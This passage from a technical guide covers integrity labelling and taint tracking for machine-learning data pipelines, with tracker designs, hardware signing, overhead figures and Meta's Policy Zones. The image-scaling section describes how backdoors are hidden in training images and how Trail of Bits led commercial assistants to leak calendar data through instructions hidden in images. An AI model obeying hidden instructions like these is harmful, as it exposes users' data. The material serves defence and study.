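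#### Clearing labels on any write

A tracker can also remove the label whenever anything writes to the data, and let only tracked operations set it again. *libdft* (Kemerlis, Portokalidis and colleagues, 2012), a tracker for compiled Linux programs, does this for data arriving from the operating system. It removes the tags from any memory the system writes to, unless a developer specifies otherwise. This default is safe for positive labels but risky for negative ones, because data from a source the developer forgot is treated as clean.

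libdft also doesn't follow floating-point and vector instructions, which process several numbers at once and are common in image decoders. When such an instruction writes a result to memory, libdft removes the tag there. With positive labels, a pipeline using libdft might therefore reject nearly every decoded photo. With negative labels, an untrusted photo could come out of the decoder clean. A system call named ioctl, which controls devices, has the opposite problem. Its command numbers are so irregular that libdft can't identify which memory it has written to, and old tags may survive.

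Timing is another problem, because a software tracker usually writes the data and the label separately. In libdft's most compact format, which packs eight tags into one byte, two threads working on nearby data can overwrite each other's tags. Kemerlis and colleagues did not see such accesses in Firefox, MySQL or Apache, and libdft's larger one-byte tags avoid the problem.

Hardware can close the gap completely. CHERI's *Architectural rules for capability use* describes a processor design in which each pointer carries a one-bit validity tag, and the hardware writes the pointer and tag in a single step. If one thread stores a valid pointer while another writes arbitrary data to the same place, no program can read the arbitrary data with the tag set. OpenTitan's *CHERIoT Memory Subsystem Technical Specification* applies this design to a small security chip, where any ordinary write clears the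 tag at that location. These tags cover only pointers. If a picture label worked the same way, it would be cleared as soon as the resizer stored its first pixel, so `apply` would have to set it at the end of each step.

#### Hashing again before use

`apply` could also store a hash of each result with its label, and the next step could recompute the hash before using the data. This catches a change however it happened, including one made by the sharpening library. It requires hashing about 9.6 megabytes for a batch of 64 small pictures. It misses changes made before the first hash or after the last, so the model should read the same protected copy that the server hashed.

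PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has a signal with less overhead. Each tensor, or array of numbers, has a version counter that goes up when an operation changes the tensor in place. According to PyTorch's documentation, the library saves the counter with any tensor it will need for computing gradients, and raises an error if the counter has gone up by the time it uses the tensor. A label tracker could do the same. However, the counter misses changes that PyTorch doesn't track, and the documentation for *torch.autograd.graph.increment_version* gives the example of a custom routine that writes through the tensor's raw memory address. Tensors created in inference mode, a faster mode for running finished models, have no counter at all. The counter can catch programming mistakes, but an attacker who can write to memory can change a tensor without increasing it.

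### How much data one label covers

A label can cover anything from a single bit to a whole running program. Suppose one of 10,000 class labels in a file comes from an untrusted contractor, and the tracker has recorded which one.

| One integrity label covers | What becomes untrusted |
|---|---|
| A byte | The bytes of that class label |
| An object | That class label |
| A record | The class label and its picture |
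| A table or file | All 10,000 class labels |
| A running program | Everything the server writes after reading the class label |

Kemerlis and colleagues chose to label bytes because most processors can't address anything smaller. Labelling every bit would require 32 tags for a single 32-bit number and complicate the rule for adding two partly tagged numbers. If each page of memory has only one label, a single tagged byte causes all the other data on the page to be tagged too. Halfond and colleagues chose to label characters because web programs constantly split and join strings. *Attack Analysis Results for Adversarial Engagement 1 of the DARPA Transparent Computing* (2016) describes an attack-detection system, tested in a US defence research programme, that also uses coarser labels, tagging whole programs as well as data. The system can lower a program's integrity tag when the program takes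 in less trusted data or code.

For the photo pipeline, one integrity label per picture usually works as well as one per byte. The model reads the whole picture, so a single untrusted pixel is reason to reject it. Byte labels would help if a later step cropped out the untrusted part. The picture and its class label should keep separate integrity labels until the server joins them, so that the log can show which of the two was untrusted.

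Lost labels do far more damage when labels are coarse. Suppose a batch of 64 photos has one label, and each photo goes through the 20 unreliable steps before batching. The batch passes only if all 1,280 steps keep their labels. If each step loses a label 1% of the time, the chance that a batch passes is 0.99¹²⁸⁰, or about 3 in a million, and training would effectively stop. For 99% of batches to pass, a step could lose a label only about once in 127,000 times. If every photo keeps its own label inside the batch, the server still loses about 18% of the photos, but it can use the rest.

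The label also needs enough detail for later corrections. In the access-control setting of Wutschitz and colleagues, a document's label changes when someone gains or loses access to it. An integrity label may have to change too, for example when a company learns that someone stole a camera's key last month. The company can't tell from a plain "trusted" label which photos that camera signed, but it can from a label such as {camera 12}. LLVM's tool has only eight basic labels, which would be enough for eight cameras. A label attached to a whole picture can include a reference to the picture's full lineage.

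### Protecting the labels from an attacker

LLVM's tool keeps labels in shadow memory, a separate region with one label byte for every byte of data. It computes a label's address from the data's address with a fixed formula, so the label for a pixel at address 0x700000001000 is always at 0x200000001000. This makes lookups fast, but an attacker who exploits a bug to write to any address can calculate where the label is and change it. Some other trackers store each label next to its variable, so one oversized write can replace both.

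libdft can protect its labels from the program it tracks. It inserts its own code ahead of the program's instructions, so before the program writes to an address, libdft looks up the label for that address. If the address belongs to the tracker, the lookup hits a guard page that no code may access, and the program stops before it can write. This depends on libdft instrumenting every instruction that the program runs. It offers no protection against a compromised operating system or a device that writes to memory directly.

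Many machine-learning pipelines are written in Python, where the obvious choice is to wrap the data in an object that holds the label. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) proposes such a wrapper for AI agents, a text type called `TaintedString` that keeps track of its origin through string operations. Any code in the same process can change the label, so a wrapper helps against mistakes but not against an attacker who can run code in that process.

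A stricter programming language can prevent this. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), an AI model writes programs in Haskell, which checks the type of every value before a program runs. In one example, an agent compiles a bibliography whose entries must all come from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The function that writes the bibliography accepts only entries of a type called `Trusted`, and the agent can get these only from the function that fetches entries from DBLP. The type checker rejects a program that tries to write an invented entry. In the photo pipeline, only the verifier could create a `Trusted` photo. Ordinary Haskell values also never change once created, which rules out most stale labels. A decoder written in C could still overwrite memory if the Haskell program called it directly.

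The server can contain the decoder by running it in a separate process that receives a file and returns pixels. An attacker who takes over the decoder then can't reach the labels of other photos. But any false pixels the decoder returns will still get a trusted label, because the decoder is part of the trusted computing base. OpenTitan isolates its pointer tags more strongly, in a separate memory that software can't read or write. Its end-to-end protection against hardware faults depends on a duplicate circuit that the project hasn't built yet.

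Labels also have to survive a restart if the server saves decoded pictures for reuse. An attacker who can edit a saved picture can often edit a label file in the same folder. *Trident* avoids this problem by treating all data from earlier tasks as untrusted when a new task begins. The photo server could likewise start each run from the signed files, although it would have to decode them again. Labels sent to another machine need their own signature.

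### When the check fails

WASP lets developers choose what happens after a failed check. In the tests, it blocked the query and logged the attempt, which is reasonable for a website because an honest user can try again. With training data, blocking an item leaves it out, which would break any guarantee in the certificate that every item on the manifest reaches the model.

If `fail` stops the whole run, anyone who can spoil one label can stop the training. If it skips the item, the same person can choose which photos the model never sees. A compromise is to set the item aside, process it again from the signed file, and stop the run if the number of missing items exceeds a preset limit. In the example with 20 steps, one retry would reduce random losses from 18% to about 3%. A library that always drops the label will also fail on the retry, which makes it easier to find. A model that steers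 a vehicle can't wait for a retry, so its designers need a safe response to a missing picture, such as slowing down.

The calling code must not be able to ignore a failed check. *Beyond Pattern Matching* proposes to signal a violation with an exception, an error that the calling code can catch. Data loaders often catch errors to skip damaged files, and such a loader would skip the offending data without reporting the violation. `deliver` should therefore be the only route to the model, and it should withhold the batch however the caller handles the error. Zhou and colleagues return type errors to the AI model that wrote the program, and the model tries again. This is safe as long as the type checker catches every violation, since a rejected program never runs.

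The log should list every batch that passed as well as every failure, so that an auditor can compare the deliveries with the manifest. For each failure, it should record the item, its label, its lineage and the step where the label changed. To help trace failures, WASP has a learning mode, intended for testing, that gives every string an identifier for the line of code that created it. After a false alarm, developers can use the identifier to find the source they forgot and add it to the trusted list.

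Halfond and colleagues expect the list of trusted sources to grow until false alarms stop. In a training pipeline, an engineer whose run has failed just before a deadline may add an unsigned class-label file to the list because that is the quickest fix. This endorses the file without checking it, so someone outside the project should have to approve each addition.

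## Approving the changes data undergoes before it reaches the model

In `apply`, a photo keeps its trusted label only if someone has approved the function that processes it. This approval matters as much as the signature check, because almost no model reads the exact bytes that a camera signed. An approver can rely on one of three arrangements: trusted code makes the change, a trusted application makes the change and signs a statement of what it did, or any program makes the change and trusted code then compares the result with the original.

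| Arrangement | What the approver has to trust | Result of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted code makes the change | The code, on every input it may receive | A wrong picture with a trusted label |
| A trusted application signs a statement | The application, plus anything that can alter its data before it signs | A false statement with a valid signature |
| Trusted code compares afterwards | The comparison and the stored original | A harmful edit passes, or a harmless one fails |

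The first arrangement suits the photo server, which decodes and shrinks every photo the same way. The second suits edits made elsewhere, such as at a newspaper's picture desk. C2PA, an industry standard for signed edit histories, works this way. The third lets people use any editing software.

Comparison saves little work if the result has to match exactly. The checker would have to decode and shrink the photo again, and the server might as well give the model the checker's copy. Two good decoders may round colours differently, so a checker might instead accept any pixel within two brightness levels of its own. But an attacker can use any difference the checker tolerates, and could stay within that limit and still create an adversarial example, a picture with tiny changes that make a model give the wrong answer.

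### YouProve

Around 2011, news organisations began collecting photos and recordings from phone users, and had trouble telling real ones from fakes. In the slides *What would you submit to MoVid ‘13?*, Cox explains why having the phone sign the raw data wasn't enough. Users need to shrink photos to save battery and bandwidth, or blur faces for privacy, and any such edit changes the hash.

Gilbert, Jung and colleagues (2011), in *YouProve*, addressed this by combining taint tracking with signing. Their system lets an untrusted app edit the data and works as follows:

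1. When an app takes a photo or records sound, a trusted service on the phone saves a copy in a log. It gives the app's copy a 32-bit tag that leads back to the log entry.
2. The app edits its copy. TaintDroid, a modified version of Android that tracks data inside apps, carries the tag through the edits.
3. Before the upload, the trusted service uses the tag to find the original. An analyser for that type of data compares the two versions.
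4. The service signs a "fidelity certificate" that lists what still matches. The phone's security chip adds a quote, a signed statement containing hashes of the phone's system software.
5. The website that receives the photo checks the quote and the certificate, and decides whether enough of the original remains.

The photo analyser was over 99% accurate at identifying regions that had changed only through cropping, compression or scaling. The audio analyser was similarly accurate at finding which parts of the original recording remained. A 5-megapixel photo took under 30 seconds, and five minutes of audio took under 70 seconds.

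That was reasonable for one upload, but at 30 seconds each, 10,000 training photos would take such a phone about three and a half days. The accuracy figure also applies to regions, not whole photos. If each photo had 50 regions and the analyser judged each region correctly 99% of the time, independently, it would get only about 60% of photos entirely right.

Gilbert and colleagues did not rely on the tracking for security. TaintDroid follows only explicit flows, so an app can lose a tag by accident or remove it on purpose. Without a tag, the service can't find the original, and the app gets no certificate. An app might also try to attach a genuine photo's tag to a fake picture, for instance by mixing in a single pixel from the photo. The analyser would then compare the fake with the genuine photo and find that they don't match.

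YouProve therefore uses the tag only to look up the original, and its evidence comes from the comparison. In the photo pipeline, the label itself is the evidence, so a stale label does more damage. An engineer worried about stale labels could apply YouProve's design to a sample of photos by using each label to find the signed file, repeating the approved steps, and comparing the result with the photo.

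### Trusted sensors and signed filters

Some later systems replaced the tracking with protected hardware that signs data at capture or after each edit. The idea of a trusted sensor is older than YouProve. *I Am a Sensor and I Approve This Message* (2010) pointed out that phone users could easily fake location readings or alter photos, and proposed two designs for trustworthy sensors. Both relied on a security chip, and the more secure one also needed additional hardware.

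Hardware for signing data inside the camera spread slowly. Starling Lab's *Secure Enclave Signing* (2022), a project with the phone maker HTC, describes the ideal as a cryptographic processor in the camera that never reveals its keys and signs only data that arrives by a fixed route. Starling Lab found that professional cameras rarely had such a processor.

A signature covers whatever data reaches the signing code, including data altered on the way. *ProvCam* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) compares the places where a phone could sign a video. If an ordinary app signs it, the operating system and many other components can alter the video first. Signing in TrustZone, a protected part of many phone processors, removes the main operating system from the trusted computing base. But an attacker could still break into the protected software, replace the sensor with a device that produces fake data,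 or change the data on the wires between chips. These attacks are a serious concern when the phone's owner is trying to fake a video.

ProvCam puts the sensor, image processor, video encoder and signing circuit in one sealed package. During a recording, the package blocks commands from the phone's main processor until the operating system sends a stop request. The prototype recorded 720p video at 60 frames per second and used less than one extra watt. ProvCam isn't designed to withstand someone who can open the package, and users have to trust the manufacturer.

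Even ProvCam signs data that has already been changed several times. Each point on a typical sensor records only red, green or blue, and the image processor estimates the other two colours from neighbouring points. It may also reduce noise and sharpen the picture, and then the encoder compresses the result. The camera manufacturer has therefore approved the first transformations before there is a signature to check.

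ProvCam leaves later edits to systems such as Vronicle, which combines the first two arrangements. *Vronicle* (Liu, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2022) runs each video filter in its own enclave, a protected area that the server's operating system can't tamper with. Each enclave does one job, such as decoding, denoising or changing the brightness. It signs the new frames together with the filter's details and the earlier history, and attaches an attestation that includes a hash of its code. Because each enclave does only one job, the hash shows which job was done, whereas the hash of a general video editor would show only that the editor ran.

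A viewer can check which filters ran, with which settings and in what order, but can't check the camera's signature, because the signature covers the original frames and the viewer has only the edited ones. Trusted code that receives the original frames has to check the signature instead. The photo pipeline has the same problem, and `load` solves it by verifying the file before decoding it.

Vronicle took about 44 seconds to upload a 10-second 720p video and apply six filters, compared with an average of 31 seconds to upload the same video to YouTube. Zero-knowledge proofs of edits would remove the need to trust the enclaves, but they are much slower. In either case, someone still has to judge the filter settings, because a genuine brightness filter can turn every frame black and produce a valid signature.

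### When an approved resize produces a different picture

Even a bug-free, approved and correctly labelled resizer can give the model a different picture from the one people see in the signed file. An image-scaling attack does this by changing only a small share of the large photo's pixels, so the full-size version looks almost normal.

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, traced this to the way scaling works. To calculate each new pixel, the resizer places a small window over the large photo and takes a weighted average of the pixels inside. It then moves the window and repeats. The distance between windows is the scaling ratio β, the old width or height divided by the new one. If the window's width σ is smaller than β, the resizer skips the pixels between windows. The share of pixels that can affect the result is at most

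r = (σₕ × σᵥ) / (βₕ × βᵥ)

where h and v stand for the horizontal and vertical directions. For a photo of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels that the server shrinks to 224 by 224, the ratios are about 17.9 and 13.4. The table applies the formula to the window widths that Quiring and colleagues found in three popular libraries.

| Method | Library | Window width | Largest share of pixels used |
|---|---|---|---|
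| Nearest neighbour | OpenCV, TensorFlow, Pillow | 1 | 0.4% |
| Bilinear | OpenCV, TensorFlow | 2 | 1.7% |
| Bicubic | OpenCV, TensorFlow | 4 | 6.7% |
| Bilinear | Pillow | 2β | 100% |
| Area (plain average) | OpenCV, TensorFlow, Pillow | β | 100% |

"Bilinear" appears twice, so an approval for "bilinear resizing to 224 by 224" would cover both a method that uses the whole photo and one that ignores at least 98% of it. Library developers can also change these widths, and the figures come from versions that were current around 2019. If the window stays the same, doubling the width and height of the uploaded file cuts the share of the photo that is used to a quarter of what it was.

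#### Why the signature and label don't help

The crafted photo was already bad when it was signed, so the pipeline can process it without violating the pipeline's certificate. A camera that signs only its own pictures gives an attacker little opportunity to get such a photo signed. The risk is greater if a person reviews photos from outside sources and signs the ones that seem good.

Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, tested what an attacker could hide from such a reviewer. They planted a backdoor in an image classifier by adding a black square to one corner of some training pictures, and used scaling to hide the square in the full-size versions. When they changed 5% of the training pictures, the attack worked almost every time, and hiding the square did not make it less effective. A careful reviewer might notice odd noise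 in the corner, but someone looking quickly would probably miss it.

Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) showed that the problem also affects commercial AI assistants. The security company hid instructions in pictures that became visible only after the service shrank them. This worked on Gemini's web page, API and command-line tool, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark. On the command-line tool, a picture caused the assistant to send the user's calendar data to an attacker's email address. The tool's connection to Zapier, a service that links apps, was set to approve every action without asking the user. Vertex AI Studio showed the user the full-size picture but gave the model the small one.

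#### Defences

Quiring and colleagues recommend area scaling, which gives every pixel equal weight. They also designed a filter that finds the pixels a vulnerable resizer would use and replaces each one with the median of its neighbours. In their tests, attackers who knew about area scaling could still produce the picture they wanted, but only by overwriting so much of the large photo that the change was obvious. The filter restored the classifier's original answer for at least 99.6% of attack pictures. On ordinary pictures, it changed the answer at most about 1% of the time.

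Both defences stop standard scaling attacks even if nobody looks at the photo. But catching an attacker who adapts to them depends on somebody noticing the changes in the large version. The defences also don't protect the model from other attacks. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2022) reports that most scaling defences fail when an attacker targets the resizer and the model together.

Trail of Bits recommends that services limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking pictures, and advises against simply choosing the least vulnerable scaling method. If a service has to shrink a picture, it should show users the version the model will receive. An assistant should also ask for confirmation before any sensitive action, whatever text a picture contains.

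A newer attack supports this advice. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, hid instructions in textured scenes such as foliage and woven fabric. In 58.75% of cases, averaged across four commercial models, the model missed the instructions at 512 by 512 pixels but reported them at 64 by 64. In a separate test on 100 pictures, the attack worked 68% of the time without a defence and 67% with area scaling. Area scaling probably barely helped because the hidden letters are broad light and dark areas that survive averaging, so the attack doesn't depend on skipped pixels. A median filter also made almost no difference, although it covered only 3 by 3 pixels, a much smaller area than Quiring and colleagues recommend for that scaling ratio.

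The effect depends strongly on image size. At 224 by 224 pixels, the photo server's setting, the average success rate was 6.85%. The risk is greater in a pipeline that makes very small thumbnails.

Zhao and colleagues had more success with a detector that compares several sizes of the same picture. It rejects the picture if text appears consistently in the small versions but not in the large one. The detector reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 61.4% to 24.3%, and from 42.5% to 15.0% when the attacker adapted to it. It rejected none of the 110 harmless pictures in the two tests, but it has to examine ten versions of every picture.

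Area scaling can block an attack without anyone noticing, so detection is also useful for revealing that someone is tampering with a dataset. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) tests two methods. One looks for the regular pattern that an attack leaves in a picture's frequencies, and the other examines the pixels directly. Both caught at least 99% of attacks that replaced the whole picture. For small local changes, such as a backdoor square, the frequency method caught 90% and the pixel method at least 75%. Attackers who knew about the frequency method could evade it, whereas the pixel method remained effective, so Quiring and colleagues recommend using both.

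For training data, the most direct solution is for reviewers to see and sign the resized 224-by-224 image. If the signed manifest contains the hash of that image's pixels, the server can check that the model receives exactly what the reviewer approved. However, a new input size requires another review.

### Text and tokens

A program called a tokeniser splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives the language model a number for each one. There are usually several ways to split the same text. A model might write "unsigned" as "un" followed by "signed", while the tokeniser turns the same word into a single token. The two versions look identical to a reader but have different numbers, and therefore different hashes.

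In *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Bileve, a method that embeds a digital signature in a language model's output. Bileve signs the IDs of the first tokens, and the recipient has to recover those IDs by splitting the text into tokens again. Verification failed on 91.1% of texts that nobody had modified. Every text passed when Feng and colleagues used the stored token IDs instead, which shows that splitting the text again caused the failures. The signature also protected only the first 44 tokens, and not the next 512, which carried it.

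Human-written text is easier to handle than model-generated text. A tokeniser with fixed settings normally splits a given text the same way every time, so a pipeline can sign the text and treat the tokeniser as an approved transformation. For model-generated text, the pipeline can either store the original token numbers or sign the text and accept that the numbers may change.

Even the text may change invisibly, for example when a website swaps one kind of space for another. Feng and colleagues therefore base their watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words, on normalised text. Their normaliser removes invisible characters, converts special forms of characters to standard ones, replaces lookalike letters from other alphabets, ignores capitalisation and reduces each run of spaces to one.

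They then replaced 30% of eligible characters with lookalikes. When they normalised the text during both writing and checking, their method wrongly reported tampering in only 1.0% of these texts and detected 98.3% of texts in which they had changed some tokens. When only the checker normalised the text, detection fell to 43.5%, because normalising had also changed the model's original wording. The signer and verifier of a signature must likewise use the same normaliser.

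The choice of normaliser also determines which changes are ignored. The standard conversion in this normaliser, called NFKC, turns 10² into 102. If a publisher signs only the normalised text, an attacker can replace one with the other and the signature will still be valid. Reducing spaces also removes the indentation that determines which lines of a Python program belong to a loop. The pipeline can prevent this by training the model on the same normalised text that the publisher signed, but that text would contain no capital letters or properly indented programs. For most training data, it is safer to sign the exact text and reject any copy that differs.

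### Checklist for approving a transformation

An approval should include a hash of the code, so that `apply` can reject any other version. Before granting it, the approver can consider these questions.

| Question | Example of a reason to refuse |
|---|---|
| Which code and settings will run? | The request says "bilinear" but names no library or version |
| Who chooses each setting? | The person who uploads a photo also chooses the crop |
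| Does the code read anything besides its listed inputs? | It loads a colour profile from a shared folder |
| How much of the input can affect the output? | The resizer's window is narrower than the scaling ratio |
| Which differences does it remove? | A normaliser turns 10² into 102 |
| Can an auditor repeat it? | Results differ between processors, and nobody has set a tolerance |
| What happens to damaged or oversized files? | The decoder fills missing parts with grey and reports no error |
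| Has anyone tested it with malicious files? | The tests used only ordinary holiday photos |
| Do reviewers see what the model will receive? | They approve full-size photos, but the model gets thumbnails |
| When does the approval expire? | It covers "the latest version", whatever that turns out to be |

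## Choosing where to track, and what it costs

`apply` carries one label per photo in the pipeline's own code. An engineer could also track data at a lower layer, with a label for each byte in memory, or at a higher one, with a label for a whole database table. Lower layers track the data more closely, but they usually slow the program more and provide less information about what the bytes represent.

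| Layer | What a tracker can follow there | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Every write to memory | Which pipeline step is running |
| Machine instructions | Everything a compiled program does on the main processor | Work on the GPU |
| Compiler | Every operation in code compiled with the tracker | Precompiled libraries |
| Language interpreter | Operations on the language's own values | The inside of routines written in C |
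| Tensor library | Each operation on a whole array | Routines that bypass the library |
| Operating system | Files and messages that pass between programs | Flows inside a program |
| Data warehouse | Queries and the tables they use | Direct edits to the stored files |

A pipeline can use several layers, although labels easily get lost where data passes between them.

### Machine instructions and compiled code

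Programs need no extra instructions to keep hardware tags like CHERI's correct. But those tags cover only pointers, and ordinary servers and GPUs have no equivalent for general data, so an engineer who wants a label on every byte has to track the labels in software.

libdft adds tracking code to a compiled program while the program runs. It doesn't need the source code, but even simple instructions can trigger extra work. She, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Neutaint*, measured the effect on libjpeg, a common JPEG decoder. They used a version of libdft that gives each byte of the input file its own tag, and their files were only about 6 kilobytes. A single run took more than 3 minutes, compared with 0.015 seconds without tracking. That is a slowdown of at least 12,000 times. At this speed, decoding 10,000 such files would take about three weeks instead of two and a half minutes.

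DataFlowSanitizer, the LLVM tool, inserts its tracking code when a developer compiles the program. This should make it faster than libdft, but the results were mixed. On a set of test files for readelf, a program that inspects compiled files, DataFlowSanitizer took 117 minutes and libdft took 161. On mupdf, a PDF reader, DataFlowSanitizer took 532 minutes and libdft took 224. She et al. attribute part of DataFlowSanitizer's running time to working out which original labels a combined label stood for. The current version of DataFlowSanitizer avoids this by giving each of its eight labels its own bit.

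DataFlowSanitizer also failed on four of the six programs, mainly because they used shared libraries that it couldn't instrument. For the photo server, the engineer would have to recompile the decoder, the resizer and the libraries they call, or write label rules by hand for any that weren't recompiled.

Neutaint trains a small neural network on a program's inputs and results, then uses the network to estimate which input bytes matter most, instead of tracing data through each instruction. It was about 40 times faster than libdft on average, and identified influential bytes with 68% accuracy, compared with 58% for libdft. Its estimates are useful for finding bugs, but they can miss some flows, and a certificate needs a rule that covers every flow.

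#### Memory

A decoded colour photo of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels takes up 36 MB, with three one-byte values per pixel. The memory needed for its labels depends almost entirely on how much data each label covers.

| Labels | Extra memory per photo |
|---|---|
| One bit per data byte | 4.5 MB |
| One byte per data byte | 36 MB |
| 32 bits per data byte | 144 MB |
| 32 bits for the whole photo | 4 bytes |

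If a server using DataFlowSanitizer decodes 64 photos at once, the photos take up 2.3 GB and their one-byte labels another 2.3 GB. After resizing, the labels take up only 9.6 MB, or 38.5 MB if the pipeline converts each colour value to a 32-bit number for the model.

The four-byte label can still identify any one of about 4.3 billion signed files, but it can't show which part of a photo came from somewhere else.

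### Language interpreters

A tracker can attach labels to the values that a program's interpreter handles, such as strings and arrays. TaintDroid, the 2010 tracker that YouProve later used, did this for Android apps. It kept one label per array to save memory, so all the pixels in an array shared a label. It didn't follow data through native code, and used general rules to label the results.

In *Anota*, Wang, Görz and colleagues (2025) gave every object in CPython, the standard Python interpreter, a label field and changed the interpreter to pass labels on with each operation. When every variable carried a label, programs in the Python Performance Benchmark Suite took about 10% longer on average. Wang and colleagues call this an extreme setup because a user would normally label only some variables. On the same suite, Valgrind and DynamoRIO, two tools that work on machine instructions, added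 more than 5,400% to the running time just to trace memory accesses, without handling any labels.

The 10% figure may not hold for a photo server. Python image programs do most of their work in libraries written in C, where a single call can shrink an entire photo. Labelling the result of that call adds very little overhead, but the interpreter can't track data inside the library. Anota can track it there if the developer recompiles the library with a modified DataFlowSanitizer, but this brings back the overhead of tracking compiled code.

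Anota is also a testing tool. It crashes the program when data breaks a rule so that a fuzzer, which tries many unusual inputs, can detect the violation. A production pipeline would need a less disruptive response.

#### Two ways to track JavaScript

*Mystra* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) compares its JavaScript tracker, Shar, with tools that add tracking statements to a program's source code. Shar hooks into the engine that runs the program and keeps the labels in a separate "shadow" machine. The test called each public function in 20 packages once. The table gives times relative to plain Node.js, a common system for running JavaScript on servers.

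| Setup | Running time |
|---|---|
| Node.js with its fastest compiler turned off | 1.28× |
| Shar | 1.85× |
| Jalangi: rewritten source, no taint tracking | 28.78× |
| NodeMedic-FINE: rewritten source with tracking | 41.95× |
| NodeMedic: rewritten source with tracking | 50.82× |

Zhang and colleagues also say that source rewriting is 22.7 to 27.5 times slower than Shar, which has overhead of its own. Part of that overhead is due to Shar not yet supporting the engine's fastest compiler. Node.js takes 1.28 times as long without that compiler, and tracking multiplies this by a further 1.44.

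The Jalangi result shows that much of the overhead of source rewriting comes from observing the program, before any tracking begins. Besides being fast, Shar detected 132 of 136 known vulnerabilities that both tools support, while NodeMedic-FINE detected 87.

Shar doesn't track implicit flows. Zhang and colleagues cite an overhead of 36.7 times for PanoptiChrome, a browser tracker that does. An engineer who needs to establish full noninterference therefore can't use Shar's figure of 1.85 times to estimate the overhead.

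#### Tracking only part of a program

Developers can reduce the overhead by not tracking code that can't affect the result. *Dynamic Taint Tracking using Partial Instrumentation for Java Applications* (Thakur, 2024) starts from Phosphor, a Java tracker whose overhead reached 62% on pmd, a program in the DaCapo benchmark suite. An analysis before the run finds the methods that could lie between a source and a sink, and Phosphor then tracks only those. Thakur reports a significant speed-up on some of the DaCapo programs.

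The tool also has to include every method that changes an array stored in an object, or the array and its labels could no longer match. Similarly, the photo server could leave its status page untracked, but it would have to track a clean-up function that writes to the picture buffers.

### Tensor libraries

PyTorch sends most operations through a dispatcher, which chooses the right routine for the data and the processor. A tracker can intercept each call there and examine its inputs and output, even when the operation runs on the GPU.

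*Dooly* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this while a language model processes a test prompt in vLLM or SGLang, two systems for running such models. Its labels describe the dimensions of each tensor, not its contents. For example, they record whether a size of 2,048 comes from the model's design or from the user's request. Engineers can use the labels to tell when two models perform the same operation and reuse a speed measurement. Across 12 models, this reuse reduced the GPU time needed for measurements by 56.4%. That figure does not measure the overhead of tracking.

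Tracking at the dispatcher alone left 448 operations without labels, because operations that create or rearrange tensors needed their own hooks. Some GPU routines written in Triton, a language for such code, bypass the dispatcher. For these, Kim and colleagues rely on the labels at the entrance to the surrounding part of the model.

Integrity labels could use the same hooks with the simpler rule that `apply` follows. Dooly sometimes has to infer labels by matching tensor sizes, which can go wrong when a batch of 8 items passes through a model that also has 8 attention heads. An integrity tracker wouldn't need to match sizes if each tensor had a single label. But if each photo in a batch keeps its own label, every operation that shuffles or selects photos must do the same to their labels.

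### Operating systems

HiStar and Flume, two research systems from the 2000s, label whole programs and the files and messages that pass between them. HiStar is a separate operating system, while Flume runs on top of an existing one such as Linux. Like LOMAC, they can stop an untrusted program from changing trusted files, whatever language it is written in. But if one server process reads both signed and unsigned photos, its single label can't show which photo influenced which result.

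The operating system checks labels only when programs exchange data or use files, so the decoder can process millions of pixels without updating a label. Wang and colleagues found that recording every system call added about 5% overhead on the Python benchmarks, which gives a rough idea of how much observing these operations slows a program. A labelling system would also have to check and update labels, and a data loader that opens thousands of small files may make many more system calls.

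### Why the figures are hard to compare

The measurements use different notations. An overhead of 10% means 1.1 times the original running time, while 5,400% means 55 times. More importantly, the libdft test kept a separate tag for every byte of the file, whereas Anota kept a label on each Python object. The large difference between their results therefore reflects the amount of detail tracked as well as the layer where tracking happens.

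The runs in the Shar test were very short, averaging 126 milliseconds, compared with 68.5 milliseconds for plain Node.js. Zhang and colleagues warn that programs with long calculations could have a higher overhead.

None of these slowdowns was measured in a pipeline that trains or runs a model. The libjpeg test is the closest to the photo pipeline, but it covers only one step. Even an accurate figure for every step might not predict training time, because data loaders usually prepare the next batch while the GPU works on the current one. Suppose the loader takes 60 milliseconds per batch and the GPU takes 100. If tracking makes the loader take 1.5 times as long, it finishes in 90 milliseconds and training time doesn't change. At 1.85 times as long, the loader takes 111 milliseconds and training takes 11% longer.

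An engineer should therefore run the whole pipeline with and without labels, on the same files and hardware, and compare the number of photos that reach the model per second. The test should run long enough to include normal file sizes and a full epoch.

### Policy Zones at Meta

Meta's Policy Zones system uses information flow control across the company's data systems to enforce purpose limitation, the principle that a company should use personal data only for the purposes it has stated. Before Policy Zones, developers wrote individual checks into their code and stored data for different purposes in separate tables. According to Meta, this required frequent audits and didn't scale to requirements that crossed dozens of systems.

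With Policy Zones, engineers attach an annotation such as `MESSAGING_DATA` to a table, column or row, or potentially to a single cell. Any data computed from it must have restrictions at least as strict. For example, a query might read a table called `message_metadata` to count how many messages each user sent, then write the results to `messages_sent`. Meta describes the checks as follows:

1. A parser reads the SQL query, written in the standard language for databases, and lists its inputs, outputs and transformations.
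2. A policy service checks whether the labels and the purpose of the query allow this flow.
3. If they do, the service issues a token with signed information about the decision.
4. The database engine presents the token when it accesses the tables, and a permission service makes a final check.

If `messages_sent` lacks the required annotation, the engineer gets an error message with suggested fixes. Sometimes the system can add the annotation itself. The parser doesn't need to examine each row, which helps Policy Zones check tens of millions of data flows a day.

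#### Logging before blocking

A new label can break jobs that other teams depend on, so Meta introduces labels in stages. Engineers first use data lineage to find where the data goes. Policy Zones then runs in logging mode, which reports forbidden flows without blocking them. Meta (2025) says investing in lineage and related tools helped it introduce purpose controls more quickly.

For each violation, engineers can label the destination, block the flow, or record that the protected data doesn't reach the destination. Meta calls the last option reclassification. Once engineers resolve all the violations, they turn on enforcement, and Policy Zones blocks any forbidden flow that a later code change introduces.

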